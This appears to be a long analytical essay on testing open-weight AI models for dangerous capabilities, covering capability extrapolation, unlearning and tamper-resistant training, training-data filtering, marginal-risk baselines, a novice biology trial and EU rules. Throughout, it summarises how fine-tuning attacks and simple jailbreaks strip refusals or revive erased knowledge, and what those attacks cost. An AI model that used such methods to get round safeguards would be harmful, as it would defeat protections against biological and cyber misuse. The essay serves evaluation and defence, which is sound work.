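Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which let them calculate an exact figure. They estimated the gain from fine-tuning on scientific text at 1,700 on one hard mathematics test, and at 1.2 million when the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one. They consider some of these values implausibly high and attribute this to the straight-line assumption. They also had to fit one such line to only two models.

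These estimates date from 2023, and developers now apply many of these methods themselves. The methods would probably add less to gpt-oss, which could already reason step by step and use a browser, than they did to the older models. Davidson and colleagues also left open how the gains change with the size of the original training run, and how much several improvements add when combined. They suggest that developers leave a safety buffer, applying protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous. For open-weight models, that buffer would have to cover improvements not yet invented.

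### What more attempts would add

Extrapolating to more attempts looks simpler than extrapolating to more training, because the model stays the same. If it has a 5 per cent chance of solving any challenge on each try, and the tries are independent, then after 27 tries it will have solved about

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75 per cent

of the challenges. Yet Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking challenges. They had fitted the formula

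pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ), where m = kᵅ

Here k is the number of tries, p is the chance of success on each and α corrects for tries that tend to fail in the same way. When α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent tries. OpenAI did not publish its values for p and α. If p were 5 per cent, an α of about 0.56 would make 367 tries equivalent to only 27 independent ones. The target is also uncertain, because the text gives it as 75 per cent but the plot's caption refers to a professional human level of 50 per cent.

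Unequal difficulty can produce the same slow climb even when every try is independent. Suppose the model has a 24 per cent chance per try on 20 of 100 challenges and a 0.32 per cent chance on the other 80. Its average chance is still about 5 per cent.

| Tries per challenge | Solved, if every challenge has a 5% chance | Solved, with 20 easier and 80 harder challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
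| 12 | 46% | 22% |
| 27 | 75% | 27% |
| 100 | 99% | 42% |
| 367 | 100% | 75% |

The model solves nearly all the easier challenges within about a dozen tries. After that, progress depends on the harder ones, which take about 300 tries each on average. A single average success rate hides this difference, so evaluators need to record results for each challenge separately.

Even those records may not be enough. In the 16 tries that OpenAI allowed, a model with a 0.32 per cent chance per try on each of the 80 harder challenges would solve only about four of them, and the other 76 would look impossible. If 30 of the 80 really were impossible and the model had a 0.51 per cent chance per try on each of the other 50, it would again solve about four, but its total could never rise above 70 per cent, so no number of tries would reach the 75 per cent target. OpenAI's formula can't represent this case,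 because it always approaches 100 per cent as k grows.

Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by randomly sampling the unsolved challenges and running the model several hundred times on each. With a model as cheap to run as gpt-oss, they could replace most of the extrapolation with measurement.

### Abrupt gains

These curves are not much use when every score is zero, as it was for gpt-oss on the simulated networks. A smooth curve fitted to zeros stays at zero, even though the model may be improving. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the model completes each one with the same probability, independently of the others. At 50 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. At 80 per cent it succeeds in 11 per cent of tries, and at 90 per cent in 35 per cent. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the final result. Evaluators can see the progress earlier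 by counting completed steps.

Partial credit doesn't always smooth out a sudden jump in scores. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer on two standard multiple-choice tests. The models still stayed near chance up to a certain point and then started to improve.

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes the improvement begin in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves the starting point further. They used this pattern to predict when larger models would begin to succeed without any fine-tuning. Their formula for a model's score is

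score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, which falls as the model improves. B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises once L falls below E, the starting point for improvement. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)ᵅ + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To make a forecast, the researchers fine-tune copies of weak models on different amounts of data, fit both equations together, and calculate E for the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

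Snell and colleagues tested this by fitting the equations to models with 3 billion parameters, then checking the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. The method could forecast results up to about four times ahead in pretraining compute on a broad knowledge test and on school mathematics, but only about two times ahead on tests of common sense and grammar. They note that OpenAI had forecast some scores 1,000 times ahead, but from models that had already begun to improve on the task.

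For a harder case, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on difficult programming problems. Without fine-tuning, even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16 per cent of them. They forecast that real progress would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta had not trained a larger model on the same data.

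A developer could use this method to get early warning about its next open-weight model. If its current model fails a dangerous task when prompted but begins to succeed after fine-tuning, a somewhat larger model may succeed without fine-tuning. For a model about to be released, the developer needs to know how much fine-tuning data would make that model start to succeed. In principle, the developer can estimate this by setting E in the second equation to the model's own loss and solving for D. Snell and colleagues did not test this use of the equation. They also expect fine-tuning on a single task to work less well for agents that must combine many skills, and attacking a network requires such a combination.

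## Testing models that were built to resist fine-tuning

Some developers try to make their models harder to adapt. They can filter dangerous subjects out of the training data, try to erase the knowledge afterwards, or train the model so that later fine-tuning works badly on it. None of these methods makes adaptation impossible, so a claim of resistance means only that adaptation takes more resources. Evaluators can test this claim by fine-tuning the protected model and an unprotected one with the same budget and comparing the results.

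In a hypothetical case, an unprotected model scores 60 on a biology test once it has stopped refusing, and the protected version scores 30. Spending $100 on fine-tuning raises the protected version's score to 35, $1,000 raises it to 50, and $10,000 raises it to 60. The protection has therefore added $10,000 to the cost of getting the model to that score, which might deter a hobbyist but not a company or a government. A developer that stopped testing at $100 could truthfully report that its model had resisted fine-tuning.

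### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further so that it does badly on a dangerous subject and about as well as before on everything else. Circuit-breaking, which Hofstätter and colleagues used to hide abilities, is an unlearning method.

Knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove often seems to stay in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, and that a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task revives the ability underneath. Tse and colleagues cite work by Łucki and colleagues in which as few as ten unrelated examples were enough to undo leading unlearning methods.

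Tamper-resistant training tries to protect the erasure by rehearsing the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which they apply after an initial safeguard such as unlearning. At each step they simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model briefly to bring the knowledge back. They measure how well the attacked version handles dangerous text, then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. The training minimises

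λ₁ × (average of L_attack over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_keep

L_attack is low when the attacked version does badly on the dangerous text. L_keep combines the unattacked model's error on ordinary text with a penalty for changes in its internal activity on that text. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance, so a larger λ₁ favours resistance but risks more of the model's ordinary ability.

The choice of L_attack mattered a lot. When the training increased the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then quickly fell. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by increasing the attacked model's uncertainty, so that it spread its predictions over many possible words. With this version, by the end of training, the simulated attacker made little progress at any point in the attack. An evaluator who watched only the first few steps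 could have concluded that either version worked.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested their safeguards with up to 26 attacks, which differed in their data, compute and settings. They assumed an attacker would use only a small fraction of the original training compute, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security that test for it indirectly. Their method, TAR, resisted the attacks far better than 12 other safeguards while keeping a similar level of general ability.

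Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this kind of claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and Che and colleagues ran their own tests in 2025. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, and that models trained with it wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities.

Other defences have had similar results to TAR. Casper and colleagues write that the inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers have found that even the best defences withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that well-known attacks can get harmful answers from models with these defences even without fine-tuning.

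### Why resistance claims fail on re-test

Someone adapting a model needs only one attack that works, but the main comparison by Tamirisa and colleagues averages the results of all the attacks. If 25 attacks left a model's score at 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, and one raised it to 65 per cent, the average would be 26.5 per cent. That is close to guessing, although anyone who found the successful attack would have a model that scores 65 per cent. Evaluators should report the strongest attack's result as well as the average.

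Evaluators who try more attacks are more likely to find a strong one. Casper and colleagues note that a safeguard can withstand some kinds of tampering and fail against others. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their 26 attacks after finding that these attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. This is good practice, but it means they had already improved the final version against those attacks, so an attack that an outsider devises afterwards is a fairer test.

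Step counts can also make one test look much larger than another. O'Brien and colleagues collected the largest number of steps and the largest number of examples per step that each research group had reported for fine-tuning attacks of this kind. Multiplying the two gives the most examples that each group could have processed. The actual number may be lower, because the two figures may come from different experiments.

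| Study | Most steps | Most examples per step | Most examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The test by O'Brien and colleagues ran for 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues' longest test, but it may have used only two and a half times as many examples.

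Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on the random seed, which fixes the order of the training examples and other arbitrary choices in a run. If an attack works with 30 per cent of seeds, an evaluator who tries two seeds will see only failures about half the time. With ten seeds, that chance drops to about 3 per cent.

A broken model can do well on some tests of tamper resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, which would also make the model useless. They therefore measured general ability as well, but their main results for dangerous knowledge report it only before the attacks. On four-option questions, a model whose output has collapsed scores about 25 per cent, the same as a working model with no knowledge of the subject. If general ability collapses during the attack, a low score on biology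 questions is not evidence of resistance.

Evaluators have no standard test that deals with all these problems. Casper and colleagues describe two toolkits from 2025 that test models against a range of tampering attacks. They think neither fully handles the sensitivity to settings, the variety of possible attacks or the different ways of measuring the resources an attack takes. They warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

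### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning the dangerous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using unfiltered text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

Their filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from biology papers. It flagged any document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main collection. The strictest version removed every flagged document. A more selective version passed them to a small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 200,000 labelled documents, and kept the ones classified as harmless. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train a model.

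The list of terms caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to remove, but in the more varied of two test collections, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP to measure what the models had learned, but found that many of the original questions could be answered without biology knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, and three other language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when shown only the answer options. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. They also made a second test that hides the options from the model and checks which answer it rates as most likely. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on both tests.

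| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| All flagged documents removed | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| The same, but with the classifier in the last stage of training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and they lost little or no general ability. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtering had only left the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. Training on nearly 100,000 documents containing such questions raised the biology score by about two points in both a filtered model and the unfiltered one, so most of the gap remained.

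They then tried to teach the models the missing biology. They fine-tuned each model on two passes through 24,453 documents about subjects related to biological threats, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with low-rank fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

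The researchers also added false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the models harder to correct. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' biology scores. The researchers suspect the biology-related text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

Filtering seems to work better for some content than for others. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning, it resisted harmful requests only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can block precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not a general willingness to comply, which requires no special knowledge.

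The evidence on filtering training data is mixed even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues think that removing a whole field gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic, and they cite a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues in which the narrower filtering did not work well. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data also seems to have had little effect on the model's biology scores. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how much compute they spent on filtering, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt worked better than another.

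### What a nine-hour test can show

The largest fine-tuning test in *Deep Ignorance* was cheap. For 6.9 billion parameters and about 300 million tokens, the formula for training compute gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

At 40 per cent utilisation, that is roughly nine H100-hours, or $26 at the late-November price. The researchers' own training speed gives a similar estimate of 8.7 H100-hours for 305 million tokens, based on one of their models that took 15,632 H100-hours to train on 550 billion tokens.

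The actual attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues don't make clear whether this covers one run or all four. If each run took that long, all four would have cost only about $400 at the H100 price.

The test shows that someone with a few hundred dollars, this collection of documents and ordinary fine-tuning skills could not easily restore the missing knowledge. This is useful because the same person could undo most other safeguards. The test is much weaker evidence of what someone with much more funding could do. The skilled developer imagined earlier, with eight H100s for a month, could repeat the nine-hour run more than 600 times. The professional team, with 64 H100s for three months, could train the whole model from scratch almost nine times.

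The model's small size also limits the result. Renting the chips for the original training run would cost only about $46,000 at the same price, so someone with ample funding would have no reason to repair this model instead of training a new one. The unfiltered version was not especially capable either, scoring 53 per cent on the full set of biology questions, compared with 72 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download.

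For a frontier model, the test would have to be much larger. The nine-hour run used about 0.06 per cent of the model's training compute. The same share for gpt-oss-120b would be about 1,200 H100-hours, or $3,400. A filtered model of that size might not resist fine-tuning equally well, because larger models tend to learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

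O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much, because anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that collecting high-quality material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Really dangerous information might be even harder to collect, but they say researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result of training on it.

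Evaluators who want to represent a well-funded adapter should therefore spend most of the extra money on data. Training on ten billion tokens of varied biology text, about 33 times as much as in the largest test, would take roughly 280 H100-hours and cost about $840 in computing. The evaluators would also need specialists to choose the text. If the filtered model still trailed an unfiltered one given the same training, the developer would have much better evidence that filtering had made the model more expensive to adapt.

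### Information supplied to the model

Filtering training data keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use a paper that a user or a search tool supplies. A developer can't easily remove that ability, because almost everything else the model does depends on it.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question and the possible answers. In the open-book version, they also saw a passage that contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book version.

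Circuit-breaking helped here because it disrupts the way a model processes a subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit-breaking resisted answering correctly even when the passage contained the answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the passage, none of the defences worked, including filtering combined with circuit-breaking.

This gap may matter less when the answer is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. Their open-book test gave the model a short passage containing the answer, but a difficult project would require the model to find several sources, identify conflicts between them and work out what is missing. A model that lacks background knowledge might do that badly.

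Evaluators could test the filtering by giving a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same fine-tuning, search tool and long tasks. If the two performed equally well, the filtering would offer little protection against someone who used both fine-tuning and search, however low the filtered model had scored on a closed-book test.

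## Comparing the adapted model with what already exists

To judge the risk an adapted model poses, a developer needs to know not only its test score but also who could use the tested ability, what those people could do without it, and how well others could defend themselves.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of a model is the harm people could do with it, whatever other tools they have. Its marginal risk is the harm that releasing it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, and 10 succeed with the tools they already have. If 12 would succeed with the new model, the release adds two successful attacks. If nobody could succeed with existing tools, the same model would add 12.

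*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. Without a baseline, researchers can agree on the facts and still disagree about the danger. For example, a model might give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information may be easy to find online.

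Kapoor and colleagues recommend that an assessor name the threat and the people behind it, and describe the existing risk and defences. The assessor should then present evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily new defences could reduce it, and state the remaining uncertainties. A fine-tuning test mainly supplies evidence of the risk the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They concluded only that those studies could not show an increase in risk on their own, not that the studies were wrong.

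The risk an open model adds beyond existing tools can vary by type of misuse. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They thought the models added considerable risk for fake sexual images of real people, which fine-tuned open models had made much easier for non-experts to produce.

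Their judgement about software flaws is now out of date. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people, though defenders can benefit too. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models.

The case for judging a model by its marginal risk is that withholding it prevents only the harm that people couldn't do without it, while everyone loses its benefits. Others favor absolute risk because existing models may already be dangerous, so a new model that adds only a little risk isn't necessarily safe. An absolute threshold also gives a developer a fixed limit to plan around, but outsiders can check it only if the developer publishes it. METR complained about this problem in the gpt-oss tests.

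Nobody can recall published weights, and people have drawn different conclusions from this. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set more conservative capability thresholds for taking action on open-weight models, because they cannot add controls later. For much the same reason, Wallace and colleagues put more emphasis on marginal risk than OpenAI had in earlier releases. Their choice makes more sense when the baseline is another open-weight model, because nobody can recall that model either. A closed model is a less stable baseline, since its provider can withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards.

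Marginal risk alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no method for weighing the benefits of a release against its risks, and that it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Choosing the baseline

Return to the invented model that scored 40 with its refusals removed and 48 after training in biology. What it appears to add depends on the comparison:

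| Baseline | Invented score | Apparent addition |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with internet search alone | 22 | 26 |
| Strongest open rival, refusals removed | 43 | 5 |
| The same rival after the same biology training | 47 | 1 |
| Weaker open rival after the same biology training | 38 | 10 |
| Closed model as the public can use it | 12 | 36 |
| Closed model with refusals removed | 60 | none |
| Human experts | 55 | none |

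If the strongest rival is already available to download, the best estimate of what the new model adds is one point. A developer that fine-tuned only its own model would report five, including four that people could get without the new release by giving the rival the same fine-tuning. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models had this bias.

Comparing the adapted model with the weaker existing model also makes the release look more dangerous than it is, in this case by nine points. A developer might then withhold a useful model for little gain in safety. But if the adapted model only matches a weak existing model, or one that has not been fine-tuned, the developer has good evidence that the release adds little, because it would add even less compared with a stronger one.

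Giving every rival the full adaptation budget would be expensive. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the developers' model with 12 open models and rates its effect on biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks as "Limited". At $1 million per model, adapting all 13 would cost $13 million. A cheaper approach would be to remove refusals from every rival and fully adapt only the strongest one or two. The evaluators could reuse their data but should search for new settings, since a method tuned to their own model may work less well on a rival.

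The strongest rival may differ from test to test, as it did in OpenAI's biology comparison. Someone planning an attack can use several models, so the baseline for each test should be the best score any available model achieves on it. Grading could also bias the comparison, because three of Beam's rivals (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) formed the jury that marked some of the biology tests. If they marked their own answers generously, their scores would be too high and Beam would appear to add less than it does.

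Human experts' scores help show how difficult a test is, but most people who might misuse a model don't have an expert to help them. A model that scores 48 could greatly help a novice who would score 22 alone, even though experts score 55. Another model could outscore the experts and still be of little use to someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Internet search alone is the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed what a novice can do. Once capable open-weight models are available, however, comparing a new release only with internet search overstates what that release adds, because the difference includes help that people can already get from older models.

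### GLM-5.2 and the closed models

In 2026, SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, compared Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 trailed both by only a few months in hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful uses). Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

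Government testers found a similar gap in hacking ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 less capable than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and about level with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, four months before GLM-5.2 came out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also rated GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks.

Longer attacks were much harder for GLM-5.2. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved none of the tasks in two sets of long ones, although it often completed the early stages. Irregular still placed its overall ability in a similar range to Opus 4.6's. An average lag of a few months therefore doesn't mean GLM-5.2 could carry out a whole attack as well as a closed model from a few months earlier.

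The refusals make a closed model hard to use as a baseline. GLM-5.2 adds a great deal compared with Opus 4.7 as a hacker would find it, but it might add nothing compared with an Opus 4.7 that never refused. The right baseline is somewhere between the two and depends on how often people can get past the closed model's safeguards. In the invented table, the closed model would score 60 without refusals. Someone who could get past them on one question in five would score about 12, if those questions were no easier or harder than the rest.

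Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer, because their safeguards can fail. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the difference between open and closed models can still be large. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and a more determined attacker might have done better.

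GLM-5.2's safeguards matter less to the comparison. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that the model may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards anyway. The baseline for later open-weight releases should therefore be GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed.

### When every release looks minor

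Each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 45 on a dangerous-capability test, the capability threshold is 60, and developers regard any gain below five points as minor. If they then release five models, each scoring three points higher than the last, the fifth reaches the threshold even though every gain counted as minor.

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Addition | Total rise since the start |
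|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 48 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 48 | 51 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 51 | 54 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 54 | 57 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 57 | 60 | 3 | 15 |

Every release passes, and the fifth reaches the threshold. If five different companies released the models, each could correctly report adding only three points.

Random error makes the problem worse. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between two models that each score about 50 per cent has a standard error of about seven points if their errors are independent. A rise of three points is too small to detect, so each developer could report that its model was "within noise" of the best rival, even though the total rise of 15 points would be about twice the standard error.

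Real steps can be larger. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, scored GLM-5.2 at 51 on its index of general ability. That was 11 points above Z.AI's previous model, GLM-5.1, and seven above the best rival open models. The index doesn't measure danger, but a developer using a similar scale for dangerous abilities could report either difference.

These comparisons also go out of date quickly. CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. Four weeks later, Z.AI announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

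A fixed absolute threshold would stop the fifth release in the example, however little it added. But if a less cautious developer published a model that scored 60 anyway, everyone else would have to withhold models that add little to what people can already download. The rule could make an exception for a model above the threshold if an equally capable open-weight model already exists. This would still stop the first model to reach 60, which a rule based only on marginal risk would not. But the exception would reward developers for waiting until somebody else went first, and one developer willing to go first would be enough to let the rest release equally capable models.

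Developers could also keep the baseline fixed for a time. If they measured every release against the original 45 and allowed a total rise of ten points, the fourth release, with a rise of 12, would fail. Somebody would still have to decide when to update the baseline. Updating it every year would allow the same drift, but more slowly.

Periodic reviews would let evaluators assess the combined effect of many releases. Every six months, for example, they could adapt the best open-weight models with the same budget and reassess society's defences. If a new model came out every two months, evaluators would find a score of 54 at the first review, and a model would reach the threshold of 60 two months before the second. Because scores would rise nine points between reviews, evaluators would need to act on any score of 51 or more, which could reach 60 by the next review. Tse and colleagues recommend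 early-warning levels of this kind, which they call "yellow lines", below the "red lines" that mark unacceptable outcomes. Models that are already public can't be withdrawn, but a review can lead to better defences and stricter rules for later releases.

A supporter of the marginal-risk approach could reply that withholding the fifth model would achieve little if another developer was about to reach 60. That depends on how long the other developer would take and what people could do in the meantime. Anthropic gave trusted defenders limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models became widely available. A delay of a few months can therefore be valuable in computer security, even if it doesn't change which abilities eventually become public. Its value in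 biology is harder to judge, because new vaccines and better screening may take much longer than software patches.

### From test scores to help for a novice

All these comparisons rely on proxy evaluations, which are harmless or partial tests used to estimate a dangerous ability. A model could gain ten points on questions about laboratory work without making a novice any more likely to finish the work. The direct way to test this is to have novices attempt the work in a laboratory with the model's help.

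Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

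The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models included o3, which OpenAI used as its reference for gpt-oss, and GPT-5 after it came out during the trial.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

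Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

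The models had done well on biology benchmarks but didn't help as much as those results might suggest. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write many benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so lack of access was not the main obstacle.

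The trial is weak evidence about a real attack. The work was easier than a real project because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and were given simplified versions of some tasks. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and they used general models, not ones adapted for biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

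For gpt-oss, the trial somewhat supports OpenAI's view that help at o3's level fell short of its High threshold, though participants could use other models and the trial could easily have missed a meaningful effect. It doesn't show how much a few extra points on a biology test would change a novice's chances. Measuring that would take trials with several models of different abilities.

A trial of marginal risk would also need a different control group. Hong and colleagues gave their control group only the internet, but before a new open-weight release the control group should also have the best existing open-weight model. If 6.6 per cent of that group succeeded, the trial would need about 320 people per group, by the standard formula, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2 per cent. That is roughly four times the size of Hong and colleagues' trial, which took eight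 weeks in the laboratory.

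## What rules ask for and what developers report

A legal duty to test adapted versions of a model before release is separate from responsibility for those versions afterwards. A law could make the modifier fully responsible and require no tests from the original developer, or it could require thorough tests without settling who is liable if a modified copy causes harm. Tse and colleagues regard responsibility for harmful modifications as unsettled.

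### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce its risks. Providers of smaller models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, but a provider that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model must still test it.

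The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Code's safety chapter calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and more computation per answer. Where misuse is part of the risk, this elicitation must at least match what realistic misusers could do. A signatory that plans to publish weights would therefore find it hard to justify testing only the version it releases. But the Code sets no budget for adapting the model, so two signatories could spend very different amounts and both claim to comply.

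The Code also calls for safeguards robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer will release the model. Its rules on protecting weights from theft exempt a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is a kind of marginal-risk test. That exemption doesn't extend to the duty to evaluate.

These duties may not have applied to gpt-oss-120b. Its training took 2.1 million H100-hours, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if utilisation was 40 per cent. That is less than a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so OpenAI's tests of an adapted copy probably went further than European law required.

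The European Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, treat someone who modifies another party's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

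The substitute figures can produce odd results. The professional team imagined earlier could use about 7 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's training compute, so adapting that model would not make the team a provider. If the team adapted a model without systemic risk whose training compute was secret, the same work would use six times the limit.

Becoming a provider brings regulatory duties, which for a model without systemic risk cover only the modification. Who must compensate the victims of an attack depends on other law, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which can treat someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer.

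### The United States

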